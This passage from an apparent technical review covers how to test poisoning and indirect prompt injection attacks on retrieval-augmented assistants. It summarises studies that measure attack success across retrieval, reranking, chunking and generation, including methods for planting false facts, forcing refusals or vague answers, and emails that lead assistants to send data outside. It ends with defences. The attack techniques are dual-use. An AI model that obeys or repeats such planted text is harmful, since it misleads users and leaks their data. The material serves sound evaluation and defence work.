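Chang and colleagues call this the first end-to-end evaluation of indirect injection with natural queries. It covers many more kinds of harm than earlier work, but Zou and colleagues had already planted instructions in corpora of millions of passages. Those instructions changed 62% to 93% of answers (see the earlier table).

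### Defences at the retrieval stage

A system can reword the question before it searches, in the hope that the planted text matches only the original wording. Chang and colleagues found that this reduced recall of the planted text by less than ten percentage points on most datasets, and that an attacker who optimised the trigger against several rewordings at once regained all of the lost recall. Rewording weakened PoisonedRAG somewhat more. On MS MARCO, its success rate fell from 91% to 79%, and the planted share of retrieved passages fell from 89% to 70%.

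Another defence is to filter out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The optimised documents had higher perplexity than genuine ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter could defeat it. Masking random tokens in the documents had a negligible effect, partly because a few surviving trigger tokens were often enough for the attack to work.

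Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack against rerankers or against retrieval that combines embeddings with keyword search. Many current systems use one or both, so retrieval rates from these experiments may not apply to them.

### How much the attacker has to know

In tests of both PoisonedRAG and the cross-entropy attack, the tester asks questions that the attacker chose in advance. The success rate therefore covers only those questions, which may be a tiny share of what users ask. Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 other questions and found that the planted texts affected retrieval for fewer than 1% of them.

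For example, suppose 2% of employees' questions are about train fares, the retriever returns the planted document for 90% of those, and the generator follows its instructions in 65% of those cases. The attack would affect 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 1.2%, of all questions. That may be enough for an attacker who wants only one employee's bank details.

The attacker doesn't have to predict the exact words of a user's question. Tests with reworded questions support this, although the rewordings may be closer to the original than real users' questions would be. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the reworded version of a long question about opening a bank account differs in only a few phrases. The agent tests are better evidence, because agents often rewrote the user's question substantially before searching and the retriever still returned the planted email. But these tests used only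 ten questions and one mailbox, so they can't show how much a question can change before the trigger stops working.

When Zou and colleagues tested an agent that wrote its own searches, PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. They don't report how often the agent retrieved the planted text, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A tester can measure sensitivity to wording directly by creating the planted text for one version of a question and then asking versions written by people who haven't seen it.

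The attacker must also be able to add text to the corpus. For a mailbox, this only takes an email address. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and their attack needs only a few. They achieved success rates of 94% to 100% with texts planted in a copy of Wikipedia divided into 21 million passages, but they added the texts directly, without having to get edits past Wikipedia's volunteers.

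People already publish instructions aimed at AI systems on the open web, and Google and the security company Forcepoint have both reported real examples. Google searched for known injection patterns in a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month, including blogs, forums and comment sections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Such a search can show that outsiders are planting text, but finding out whether a retriever returns that text requires running questions through the retriever.

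Write access is much harder to get if only a few employees can edit the corpus, as with a staff handbook. The attacker may then need to be an insider or take over an employee's account. A realistic test therefore adds the planted text through a route the assumed attacker could use, such as an email from outside the company. Writing the text straight into the index would skip any checks on new documents.

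## Following planted text through chunking and reranking

A planted document that ranks in the retriever's top k can still fail to change the answer. The system may have split it into chunks that are less effective separately, a reranker may drop it, or the generator may ignore it. Many published tests skip one or more of these steps, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a user would experience.

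### Frozen-context and end-to-end tests

A frozen-context test skips retrieval by putting the hostile text into a fixed list of passages. The test takes little compute and isolates the generator well, but it can be especially misleading when the attacker edits an existing document, because the edit changes the document's embedding and therefore its rank.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, compared this kind of test with an end-to-end one, in which they edited the document in the corpus, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline. They recorded three yes-or-no results for each query:

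- Retrieval survival: the edited document is among the ten that the retriever passes to the reranker.
- Reranking exposure: it is among the five that the reranker passes to the generator.
- Generation success: the answer contains what the attacker wants.

Each result requires the one before it. Suppose the retriever returns a planted travel document for 80% of employees' questions about train fares, the reranker passes it on in 60% of those cases, and the generator repeats its false deadline in 70% of the cases where it receives the document. The end-to-end success rate is

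0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34

A frozen-context test of the same document would report 70%, about twice as much.

Multiplying the rates gives the end-to-end rate only if each one is measured on just the cases that passed the previous stage. Yin and colleagues report all three rates as shares of all queries, so their last figure is already the end-to-end rate, and multiplying the three would count some losses more than once.

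### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a seller who edits a product's listing so that an AI shopping assistant will recommend the product. They used Amazon ESCI, a public collection of shopping queries and products with human relevance ratings, and drew 200 queries for each of two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding model. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was both the reranker and the generator, which had to recommend three products.

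For each query, they attacked the product the reranker had originally ranked tenth and, in separate runs, the one ranked sixth. The generator received only five products, so neither would have reached it without the attack.

The seven attacks fall into three types. The fixed override adds the same instruction to every listing, telling the model to treat that listing as the most relevant. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to improve the added text over several rounds. SRP, RAF and STS use gradients to optimise a string of about 30 tokens.

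The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, as percentages of all queries, averaged over the two retrievers. The last column comes from a frozen-context test that skipped retrieval but kept the reranker.

| Attack | Retrieved | Passed on by reranker | Recommended | Recommended in frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
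| CORE-reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On average, about 80% of the edited listings stayed in the top ten retrieved results, and the edit pushed the other 20% out. The fixed override hurt its own listing's retrieval the most, since its text is unrelated to the shopper's query and dilutes the words that are relevant.

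Yin and colleagues attribute the override's poor final result mainly to retrieval, but the reranker stopped nearly as many listings. It passed on only about a third of the override listings that the retriever returned, compared with 69% in the frozen-context test. Position may explain part of this gap, because the frozen-context test always put the attacked listing last in the reranker's input, and the reranker tended to rank attacks higher when they came late. In a separate test, moving the override listing from tenth to sixth place in the input cut its chance of a top-three rank from 66% to 31%. The generator had the opposite bias, so a frozen-context result depends partly on where the tester places the attacked listing.

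CORE-reason did slightly better with real retrieval than without it. Its text tends to repeat the shopper's query, which raises the listing's similarity to that query, much as in PoisonedRAG. This helped more with the embedding retriever than with BM25.

### How much did the frozen context overstate?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated these attacks, but their results support this only for some attacks and starting positions.

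For products in tenth place, the average success rate fell from 30.0% in the frozen context to 22.7% end to end. For products in sixth place, it barely changed, going from 32.9% to 33.1%. Both CORE attacks succeeded more often when the retriever could move the edited listing up, which offset losses for the override.

The gradient-based attacks are a weak example of a threat that retrieval removes, because they ended at 2% or less but had barely exceeded 2% in the frozen context. They had already failed with this reranker and generator, even though Yin and colleagues had optimised them on the same model.

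Earlier researchers also left out the reranker, but the frozen-context results in the table include it. Yin and colleagues came closer to the earlier method in a test that gave the generator all ten products directly, with the attacked one last. This test overstated the success of TAP, which worked for 77.5% of queries, nearly twice its end-to-end rate. It understated the other three attacks. The two CORE attacks succeeded for about 30% of queries, compared with 47% and 54% end to end, and the override succeeded for 11%, also below its end-to-end rate.

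A reranker can help an attacker by moving the attacked document up or by removing competing documents. For example, a generator that picked three products at random would include any given one 30% of the time from a list of ten and 60% from a list of five. In another frozen-context comparison, adding a reranker that only reordered the ten products raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Keeping only the reranker's top five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points, mostly because TAP's listings often ranked between sixth and tenth.

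These results come from one model and one kind of search. Yin and colleagues used only product titles and descriptions, while a real shop could also rank by sales and customer ratings, which are harder for a seller to fake. The order of the attacks might differ with another reranker.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise the edited listings. Three off-the-shelf detectors caught few or none of the CORE listings, the most successful attacks. The paper classes CORE as prompt injection, but the CORE examples read like enthusiastic buying guides and contain no commands, so a detector trained to find commands has little to detect. The team then trained one of the detectors on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. It scored 96.9% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When only about one listing in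 ten was an attack, F1 fell to 81.2% and about 29% of the alarms were false. The training data included all seven attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would recognise a new one.

### What chunking does to planted text

Product listings are short, and each one in this experiment stayed in one piece. A chunker splits longer documents before they are ranked, so if an attacker optimised a document as a whole, each chunk may rank lower than the whole would have.

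Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure this loss with the signal retention rate:

signal retention rate = max sim(q, c) / sim(q, D)

Here q is the question, D is the planted document, and sim is the retriever's similarity score. The maximum is over all chunks c that the system makes from D. If the whole document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and its best chunk has 0.56, the rate is 0.70. According to Nie and colleagues, a chunk needs a rate of about 0.70 for rerankers to pass it on reliably.

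They calculated the rate for 100 planted documents on Natural Questions. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and, for two newer attacks, 0.30 (Joint-GCG) and 0.34 (RAG Paradox). Every document from these three attacks had a rate below 0.70. With 512-character chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was about 0.71.

A 128-character chunk holds only about 20 words, compared with 100 in the original RAG system, so the lowest figures describe an unusual configuration. They are also surprisingly low for PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts begin with the target question. A question from this dataset usually fits into 128 characters, and a chunk that contains little else should be at least as similar to the question as the whole document is. The chunk boundaries may have fallen in unfavourable places, or the planted documents may have been longer than the original ones.

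The signal retention rate is also an incomplete measure. If the first chunk holds the question and the second holds the false answer, the first can rank highly and still have no effect, like the question-only texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments. A tester should therefore check which chunk the retriever returned and whether it contains the harmful statement.

Nie and colleagues also measured attack success on final answers. With only a retriever and a generator, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 86% to 93% of Natural Questions items, depending on the generator. Adding chunking and a reranker cut this to 12% to 15%. Across all three datasets, the same additions reduced Joint-GCG's success rate to between 27% and 37%, and RAG Paradox's to between 14% and 24%.

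They then built an attack called CRCP for this pipeline. It scores each candidate document by its individual chunks, using several chunk sizes and randomly shifted boundaries. The score favours chunks that rank well with both a retriever and a reranker and that stay close to the question throughout. The resulting document consists of short passages that each contain the question's subject and the false answer. The attacker needs models similar to the victim's to optimise against, but not the victim's own models.

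CRCP's median signal retention rate was 0.81 with 128-character chunks and 0.95 with 512-character chunks. In the full pipeline, it succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions. With 128-character chunks, its success rate fell to about 80% to 86% when the system embedded each chunk separately. It fell further, to 70% to 77%, when the embedding model processed the whole document before dividing it, because the surrounding text dilutes the effect of any one passage.

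Nie and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. With GPT-4o as the generator, success fell from 92% to 56% without the reranker score, to 61% without the shifted boundaries and to 43% without the score for closeness to the question. With only the retrieval score, it was 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. The paper calls the reranker score the most important part, but removing the closeness score reduced success more. The older attacks had low success rates in this pipeline because they were a poor fit for it, so those rates don't show that the pipeline is safe.

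### Short planted texts in long documents

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; not the GGPP team) reaches a similar conclusion about document length. Older attacks did well when documents were too short for the system to divide, but much worse when a chunk boundary fell inside the planted text. Many benchmark corpora consist of short passages, so tests on them may miss this weakness.

The Confundo attack uses a small language model trained to write planted text. During training, the software splits each text at a random point and rewards the model according to whichever part works better, so the model learns to write text that still works after a badly placed split. The attacker hides one such text in an otherwise harmless document, without knowing the target system's chunk size, retriever or generator.

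The main tests used chunks of 128 tokens and gave the generator the three most similar ones. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8B as the generator, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time and the next best attack, AuthChain, 54%. Length probably contributed to the gap, since AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, more than a 128-token chunk usually holds, while Confundo's averaged 31. Larger chunks helped some of the older attacks but made Confundo slightly less effective, because more harmless text surrounded the planted passage.

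The chunk size of 128 in this experiment is in tokens, or roughly 100 words, while Nie and colleagues give theirs in characters, so this experiment's chunks are about five times as long.

When Hu and colleagues removed the part of the training that prepares the planted text for document processing, the share of questions that retrieved the text fell only from 100% to 91%, but the success rate fell from 88% to about 60%. This suggests that a damaged text often still reaches the generator but no longer has the intended effect on its output. Neither recall nor the signal retention rate would measure that loss.

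A reranker's effect on planted text probably depends on whether it removes chunks or mostly reorders them. Nie and colleagues found that the reranker's preferences were critical in their pipeline, where it selected a smaller set of chunks and could remove the planted one. In the Confundo experiment, reranking had little effect. With a reranker, Confundo still succeeded on 78% of questions and AuthChain on 55%, about the same as without one. Hu and colleagues say this is because the order of the entries hardly changes the answer, which suggests that their reranker mostly rearranged chunks that the generator would have received anyway. Predicting a reranker's effect therefore requires knowing how many chunks go in and how many come out.

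When Hu and colleagues also tested the attacks with reworded questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7% and the older attacks' rates fell by 40% to 50%. Even an end-to-end test can therefore overstate a threat if it repeats the attacker's exact question.

### An early end-to-end test

Researchers noticed the gap between ranking and final answers before these pipelines became common. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested older methods for raising a document's search rank on a complete question-answering system. Their planted documents contained false answers rather than commands, so the experiment tests knowledge poisoning, although the paper's title refers to "indirect prompt manipulations".

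The corpus held 3,000 unrelated documents and correct documents for 119 questions. The default system used 1,000-character chunks, gave six of them to Llama3-8B and had no reranker. De Stefano and colleagues classified each answer as correct, false, both or neither. Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time at best, or up to 60% if answers classified as both also counted as successes.

A higher rank didn't reliably produce a false answer, partly because of chunking. Each ranking method adds a trigger, which Chang and colleagues call a trigger fragment. When the trigger was at the start of the document, it often ended up in a different chunk from the false statement. With this placement, an average of 18.3% of answers were false, about the same as the 19.3% for documents with no trigger. When the trigger came directly before the false statement, the average rose to 27.4%. De Stefano and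 colleagues say that moving the trigger there typically doubles the share of false answers, but the average increase was about 50%, and the share more than doubled for only one method.

The most effective inserted trigger was also the simplest, the user's question itself. When it was placed next to the false statement, 38.7% of answers were false. The more elaborate gradient-based triggers were often no more effective than using no trigger.

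Changing the system's settings gave little protection. Larger chunks and most rerankers made only a marginal difference, and the one reranker that made the attacks less effective also halved the system's accuracy when there was no attack. De Stefano and colleagues then combined the settings that had looked safest, including GPT-4 and 12 retrieved chunks. The system gave more correct answers and fewer mixed ones, but between 17% and 43% of answers were still false, depending on the attack.

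The numbers of planted and correct documents had a clearer effect. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six planted documents per question produced false answers about 60% of the time when the corpus held one correct document, and about 45% of the time when it held four.

The models and ranking methods in this experiment are now old, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current systems. CRCP and Confundo did far better in pipelines with the same stages because their designers took chunking into account.

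### Edited documents and foreign ones

Chang and colleagues found that planted text without an optimised trigger never reached the top five. Results from two other studies may seem to contradict this. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, even a fixed instruction with no optimisation survived retrieval for 59% of queries. In De Stefano and colleagues' test, planted documents without triggers supplied an average of 1.9 of the six chunks that the generator received.

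The experiments started with different documents. Chang and colleagues added a foreign instruction unrelated to any of the questions. Yin and colleagues edited a product listing that was already in the top ten. The listing kept most of its original text, so it usually stayed similar enough to the query to remain there. De Stefano and colleagues added new documents, but each was about the subject of its target question, unlike most of the corpus.

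Text on the right subject could rank well without optimisation, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Editing a document and adding a new one also correspond to different attackers. A seller on a shopping site, or a contractor who maintains a page in the company's travel guide, can edit a document that already ranks well, but has to avoid lowering its rank. A stranger who sends an email has to get a new document to rank well. For the first attacker, a tester should edit real documents at several starting ranks and rebuild the index each time. For the second, the tester should add new documents, including some on the right subject without an optimised trigger, since a stranger can easily write those.

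## Testing what the model does with planted text it reads

Once planted text is in the generator's context, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack, and each attacker goal needs its own check. In the travel example, an attacker may want the assistant to give a false deadline, give no deadline, or send someone's bank details to a stranger.

| Outcome | What the travel assistant does | What the tester checks |
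|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong answer | Says the deadline is 90 days | Whether the answer presents the attacker's claim as true |
| Refusal | Says it can't find a deadline | Whether it answered the same question before the attack |
| Vague answer | Says deadlines vary and sources disagree | How useful the answer is, on a graded scale |
| Data leak | Puts a colleague's bank details in a web address | Whether the secret appears in anything that leaves the system |
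| Unwanted tool call | Emails an outsider | The log of tool calls and their contents |

A tester who searches the answer for the attacker's words can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one. The answer "One document says 90 days, but the policy says 30" contains the false deadline but doesn't endorse it. An assistant can also email an outsider and then answer the employee's question correctly, and a tester who checks only the answer will miss that attack.

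### Obeying an instruction and believing a false statement

An indirect injection can make the assistant answer "90 days" only if the generator follows the injected instruction. A poisoned document can produce the same answer if the generator treats the document's false statement as true.

A retrieved document has no authority over the assistant, so developers can train a model on a fairly general rule against acting on instructions in retrieved text. A model that always followed this rule could still repeat planted falsehoods, and the rule can't be extended to statements because a RAG system exists to report information from its documents. If the company had extended the deadline, 90 days would be the right answer, and the true notice could match the false one word for word. To tell them apart, the system needs other evidence, such as who wrote the document or whether other documents support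 it.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a large gap between how often models follow planted instructions and how often they accept planted false facts. They had five models turn industrial documents, such as chemical safety sheets and supplier offers, into structured records. Some attacks used instructions to override the model's task, and others used a false fact to replace a true one. Claude Sonnet followed none of the instructions but entered the false information in 45% of trials. GPT-4o followed the instructions in 30% of trials and entered the false information in 100%.

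This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test of belief. The falsification attacks stated that a fact was wrong and needed changing, which is partly an instruction. The rates also combine attacks hidden in the document with attacks added to the end of the prompt, which worked more often. The paper also has careless inconsistencies. It gives the Claude model's name as "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one section and "Claude Sonnet 5" in another, and it reports 3,000 attack trials, although the design it describes would produce 4,500.

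For a cleaner comparison, a tester can write two versions of the same document, one that instructs the model to give the false answer and one that only states that answer, and put both in the same position in the context. A third version with a genuine policy change shows whether the model still accepts correct new information. *Beyond Belief* (2026) uses a similar control, pairing false notices with genuine requests. It also scores how credible a model finds a notice separately from whether the model carries out the harmful action, since a model could express doubt about a notice and still act on it.

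### Forcing a refusal

An attacker may only want to stop the system from answering. A restaurant owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. They point out that users can't fact-check a refusal, and that models often decline questions even without an attack.

Their attacker plants one "blocker" document per question. Like PoisonedRAG's planted texts, it begins with the question, which put it in the top five results more than 97% of the time. The researchers compared three ways to write the rest, including an instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer, and a passage by GPT-4-Turbo that made refusal seem appropriate, usually without giving an instruction.

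The third was a string of 50 tokens found by trial and error. The software tries up to 32 random replacements for one token at a time, queries the RAG system with each version, and keeps the one whose response is most similar to a chosen refusal. The attacker has to edit the document and query the victim's system many times, but doesn't need to know which models the system uses.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of two datasets on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after, whether or not the original answer was correct. The optimised strings jammed 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model, dataset, retriever and type of refusal. The plain instruction jammed more questions in some settings, reaching 90% for two Llama 2 models on Natural Questions when the requested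 reply was that they lacked information. The GPT-4-Turbo passages usually jammed the fewest.

Embedding similarity could miss a refusal. In one case, the system wrote a long apology saying that its context didn't give the number of seasons of the TV series *Goliath*, but the embedding of this refusal was much closer to that of the original answer (0.78) than to that of the refusal the attacker had aimed for (0.34). The researchers therefore used GPT-4-Turbo to judge whether each response answered the question, and also searched for the phrase "I don't know".

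The optimised strings transferred poorly to other models. Strings made for one small model jammed at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues optimised directly against three commercial models, they jammed one to three questions out of ten on each, but ten questions are too few to rank the models.

A test on 20 questions is also relevant to the difference between obeying planted text and believing it. The test used StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to ignore injected instructions. The table gives the share of questions jammed when the attack aimed to make the model refuse for lack of information.

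| Model and attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-7B, optimised string | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised string | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, optimised string | 35% | 50% | 5% |

StruQ made two of the three models much less likely to obey the instruction, but it didn't stop the strings, which contain no instruction. SecAlign reduced the effect of both. Training a model to ignore planted instructions can therefore help against other planted text, but a tester can't assume that it will. The strings weren't false statements, so this experiment doesn't show whether SecAlign would stop a model from repeating a plausible falsehood.

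### Vague answers

An employee who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call soft failure, in which the system responds fluently and on topic but never commits to an answer. If asked about the train fare, the system might reply that reimbursement periods depend on many factors and that departments publish conflicting guidance.

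The DEJA attack plants one document containing the question, a passage that introduces the subject, and a passage that makes a firm answer seem unwise. A language model picks one of six themes for the document, such as conflicting sources or missing context, and writes several versions. The software tests them on a generator, then combines and revises the best ones for up to ten rounds.

GPT-4.1 mini rates each response for usefulness from 1 to 5 to guide the search. A score of 4 or more means the response effectively answers the question. Scores from 2.0 to 3.5 count as soft failures, and anything below 2.0 counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues began with 100 questions from each of three datasets and dropped the 5 to 33 per setting that the system couldn't answer well even before the attack. They also retrieved one extra passage so that the planted document didn't push out a genuine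 one.

With one of the two retrievers, DEJA caused soft failures on 82% to 92% of questions from Natural Questions, 94% to 98% from FiQA and 80% to 82% from HotpotQA. The generators were Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The FiQA results are the least informative, because financial advice often has no single answer and every other attack in the comparison also caused soft failures on at least two-thirds of the FiQA questions.

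DEJA had an advantage in this comparison because it optimised for the same score that determined success. Human ratings of 50 responses per dataset agreed closely with GPT-4.1 mini's, so the effect isn't just a result of using that model as the judge. But the results depend heavily on which outcome is measured, as the next table shows for Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA. Its last column is the sum of the other two.

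| Attack | Vague answer | Refusal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to be non-committal | 16.2% | 78.6% | 94.9% |
| Jamming, adapted to cause vagueness | 26.7% | 38.0% | 64.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to cause vagueness | 29.1% | 38.9% | 68.0% |
| DEJA | 79.9% | 13.7% | 93.6% |

DEJA produced far more vague answers than the plain instruction, but the two left employees without useful answers about equally often. The exception was Natural Questions, where DEJA did so more often.

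DEJA's documents transferred much better than the jamming strings. Documents made with Llama-2-7B caused soft failures on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is probably because the documents contain claims in ordinary prose, which any model can understand, whereas an optimised string depends on the peculiarities of one model. On Natural Questions, the rate was 84% for Llama-3-8B but only about 53% for two newer Qwen models.

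Some of these answers are also defensible. If one document says the official records conflict, a careful model should mention that claim. The model's mistake is letting one unsupported claim of conflict outweigh several documents that agree. A tester can check whether the response still gives the answer the other documents support.

### An email assistant under attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge of the same name, in which hundreds of people attacked a single email assistant. Each participant wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a message with specified contents to an outside address. Participants couldn't see the assistant's output but learned which steps of their attack had worked.

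The challenge had four levels. At levels 1 and 2, a simulated user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. At levels 3 and 4, the user asked about a named topic, and a retriever returned the ten most relevant emails. Level 4 also required the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open Microsoft model, or GPT-4o-mini, and used one of five defences. The first, spotlighting, marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The next three were detectors that looked for attacks using a text classifier, another language model as a judge, or changes in a model's internal activations. The fifth combined the other four.

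Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. The table shows what happened to the retrieved emails from the first phase, which had about 371,000 submissions.

| Stage | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
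| Contents were also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the first column, less than 1% of submissions, succeeded end to end. But about 24,400 emails, or 6.6%, made the assistant take exactly the action the attacker wanted, and the detectors caught 88% of those.

The end-to-end rate per submission understates what a determined attacker can do, because it includes everyone's early failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore report the share of teams that eventually succeeded. At level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the language-model judge and 17% beat all the defences at once. Successful teams failed an average of 89 times before first beating the classifier and 506 times before first beating the judge.

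The second phase used stronger defences, and no participant beat all of them combined on GPT-4o-mini. That phase didn't test retrieval, because it used only the first two levels, where the email always reached the model. Even at levels 3 and 4, participants knew the topic of the user's question in advance.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on other models without adapting them. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, compared with less than 5% for attacks on it in earlier benchmarks.

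Those benchmarks mostly use stock commands, while many of the challenge emails resemble ordinary office correspondence. In one successful email, the attacker asked in a friendly tone whether the reader had remembered to send a promised confirmation. A model that acts on this email follows the instruction partly because it treats a false claim about what the user had agreed to do as true.

GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on techniques from the challenge. They succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. The software didn't revise failed attacks, so a persistent attacker should do better.

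### Frontier models in 2026

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark applies 1,130 attacks to 28 scenarios that involve writing code, using tools or operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

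| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate with a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison, so the gap between its models and its competitors' needs independent confirmation.

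A low success rate for one attempt can also be a poor guide to the risk from many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate with 100 attempts would have been over 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so testers need to measure the rate for many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

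The success rate of injection also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attacks that adapt to the model also succeed more often. Against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. Both rates are well above the benchmark's 0.5% for a single attempt, although the scenarios also differed.

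Opus 5 did best in a browser test, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real web pages, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted only attacks that the model encountered, so failing to reach a hostile page didn't lower the attack success rate. That rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's newer safeguards. A company that uses the same model through its own software may not have those safeguards.

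TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, with average rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's 3.77% doesn't contradict the 20.0% on Anthropic's benchmark, because that benchmark measures success within 15 attempts. The two tests do rank the versions differently. Sol was the least robust of the three against indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, but Schneier on Security quotes Anthropic's finding that it was the most robust version of GPT-5.6.

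Results also depend on the attacker's skill. In a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human testers in 13%. When human testers rarely succeed, they may therefore have only missed the attacks that work.

These results describe models from before September 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### What older results say about these models

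In published tests, 2026 frontier models resist planted instructions far better than Llama 2, early Qwen models or GPT-4o, so attack rates measured on those older models are not estimates of how often a frontier model follows such instructions. The older experiments still show how an attack works and which outcomes to score. They also apply directly to the many systems that still run on small or older models, which are cheaper and which a company can host itself.

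There is much less reason to assume progress against false statements. The system-card results above measure only whether a model carries out an attacker's instructions. The most capable models in the soft-failure experiments were small commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, and Watson and colleagues' 45% for Claude Sonnet comes from attacks that mixed false facts with instructions. These results don't show how often Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would be misled by a plausible planted document, so a company that uses one of them has to test it with false statements as well as instructions, using its own prompt and documents.

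## Testing a defence

A company whose travel assistant repeats planted deadlines can remove suspicious passages before they reach the generator, have the generator answer from each passage separately, train it to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or restrict what the assistant may do after reading such text. The survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) also describes methods in which several AI agents vet the documents together.

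Every defence needs to be tested both with and without an attack. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustRAG* that a model could avoid every attack by refusing every question.

### Filtering the retrieved passages

Perplexity filters are suited to detecting attacks that plant optimised strings of tokens, such as corpus poisoning. They are poorly suited to detecting the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, because its false passages are ordinary English. Si and colleagues also mention RevPRAG, a detector that uses a model's internal activations to look for poisoned input, much as the GGPP probes do for altered queries.

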